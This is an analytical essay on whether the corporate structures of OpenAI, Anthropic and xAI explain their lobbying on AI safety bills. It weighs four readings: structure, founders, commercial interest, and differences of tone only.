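OpenAI was bound to its mission both before and after its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The restructuring added a rule that directors must put the mission first on safety and security. If the rule had changed the company's lobbying, the change should have appeared fairly soon. In the first six months, OpenAI welcomed a New York law that had already been rewritten to suit it, and promoted a shield from liability for catastrophes. It first supported a measure that would burden it, the Illinois audits, nearly seven months after the restructuring.

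By then much else had changed. California's law was in force, staff had confronted Chris Lehane over the company's policy work, and Anthropic had embarrassed OpenAI over the shield. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, before the larger requests of August and September. OpenAI's later conduct does weaken one alternative explanation, that it muted its opposition in 2025 only to get its restructuring approved. In that case it should have become bolder once the attorneys general had finished their review, but it became more supportive.

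Public opinion shifted over the same months. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* cites a CNN count of more than $35 million in campaign advertisements opposing data centres by August 2026. Nearly 8% of video advertisements mentioned data centres, up from 1% a year earlier. Voters were angrier about electricity, water and jobs than about incident reports, so this pressure doesn't explain why OpenAI asked for audits in particular, although it did make a reputation for fighting all regulation more damaging.

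xAI looks at first like the better experiment, because Musk controlled it both with and without a mission in its charter. But it has almost no "before". According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was a benefit corporation only from April 2023 to May 2024, and it is not known to have taken a position on any safety bill in those 13 months. Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 came three months afterwards.

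The company's behaviour has varied since then, though its mission has not changed again. After Musk's endorsement, xAI was silent on SB 53, accepted part of the European code and sued Colorado. In the meantime it merged with X and then became part of SpaceX. Dropping the status apparently mattered little inside the company, since it continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation until at least May 2025.

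### Who decided the positions

No known published document shows a board, the Trust or the Foundation deciding what to say about a safety bill. The letters and proposals carry the names of executives such as Amodei, Jason Kwon and Lehane. A board could have approved any of them in advance, but neither company is known to have said that its board did.

Anthropic's share-offering documents give the Trust power over who sits on the board. The Trust must also receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but a letter about a state bill is very unlikely to do that. Press accounts of the prospectus describe no right to approve lobbying. They also indicate who is likely to speak for the company. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists Jack Clark, who has led Anthropic's policy work, among the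 founders who jointly hold the controlling share.

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general does not mention lobbying. The Foundation's safety committee has asked for delays to models, but there is no sign that it has ever asked for a change to a lobbying letter. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, is a likely source of internal messages about lobbying, but no message known so far shows who decided OpenAI's position on a bill.

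The best evidence of insiders changing a position involves OpenAI's employees. They complained about the company's policy work in the weeks before it disowned the Illinois shield, and they helped push Greg Brockman to withdraw his second $25 million.

### Four readings of the record

Corporate form may matter, at least at Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic's PBC status matters more than OpenAI's foundation and could lead some investors to discount the shares. But OpenAI's business is now a PBC too, and Delaware law requires both boards to balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the public, so any difference between the companies must come from something other than PBC status.

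The better argument that structure matters is that a PBC's directors may accept a costly rule without finding a business reason. By June 2026, the only two developers asking Congress for detailed binding rules were the two with a mission in their charters. Anthropic proposed a power to block models two months after the Trust's appointees became a majority of its board, but it announced Mythos in the same month that the majority changed, which could also explain the proposal. OpenAI's record before 2026 is even harder to reconcile with this argument, because its directors had the same permission and did not use it.

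A second reading is that founders and staff explain both the corporate structure and the stance on regulation. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to build safer AI, then gave Anthropic a charter and a Trust that reflected that aim. thezvi expects the founders to keep running Anthropic for a long time, whatever the Trust does. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration* relays a Wall Street Journal report that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took the company's hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that it would not support his agenda.

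This reading explains more of the record than the first, including Musk's support for SB 1047 and the staff revolt at OpenAI. It also explains why Hassabis's worries had so little effect on Google, where he lacks voting control. Its weakness is that leaders' stated convictions change. Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023 and told it in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Because this reading relies on convictions, it needs a way to tell in advance which ones will last.

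Anthropic's rules may eventually provide a test. If the group holding the controlling share includes fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears but the Trust remains. If Anthropic's lobbying then remained similar under new managers, that would be a reason to give the structure more of the credit.

Sacks preferred a commercial explanation and accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Arthur Mensch believes some large companies exaggerate the danger of extinction to win rules that would lock out smaller competitors such as Mistral, which he runs. Other critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products as too powerful to be safe, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

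Commercial interest explains the ordinary corporations' lobbying well, and also OpenAI's request that competitors adopt safeguards it had already paid for. Anthropic appears to risk little contract revenue by defying Washington, since its prospectus shows that government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. But the same prospectus shows that it could lose much more than those contracts. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. In June export restrictions led it to switch off two models for every customer.

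These measures are imperfect evidence about safety bills, because the dispute with the Pentagon was over military use of Claude. But Anthropic itself has linked its policy positions to business risks. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* relays Politico's account of the prospectus, in which Anthropic warned that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could bring investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in procurement and visa trouble for its employees. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk, so the warning doesn't show how large Anthropic thinks the danger is, but it does suggest that speaking up had risks as well as publicity value.

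The last reading is that the developers differ mostly in tone. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued in September 2025 that every American frontier developer opposed strong regulation to some degree, and that the bills some of them supported were weak. He was largely right at the time, though Anthropic's 2024 proposal on liability was an exception. The Future of Life Institute also finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI do less about safety than their statements suggest.

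The companies' record on voluntary promises also supports him. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Two of the four are mission-bound. Anthropic and OpenAI now endorse the option of a slowdown, but only if competitors in several countries agree to it under terms everyone can verify. thezvi concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down alone.

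Stein-Perlman's claim needs revising for 2026. Mandatory outside audits go beyond transparency, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed them in Illinois while legislators could still remove them. Anthropic has also asked for the government to have the power to stop a release. OpenAI's plan does not include this power, so the two companies still disagree on substance. His claim holds up better for federal legislation. Since July, the FRONTIER Act has included an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and no developer is known to have endorsed it.
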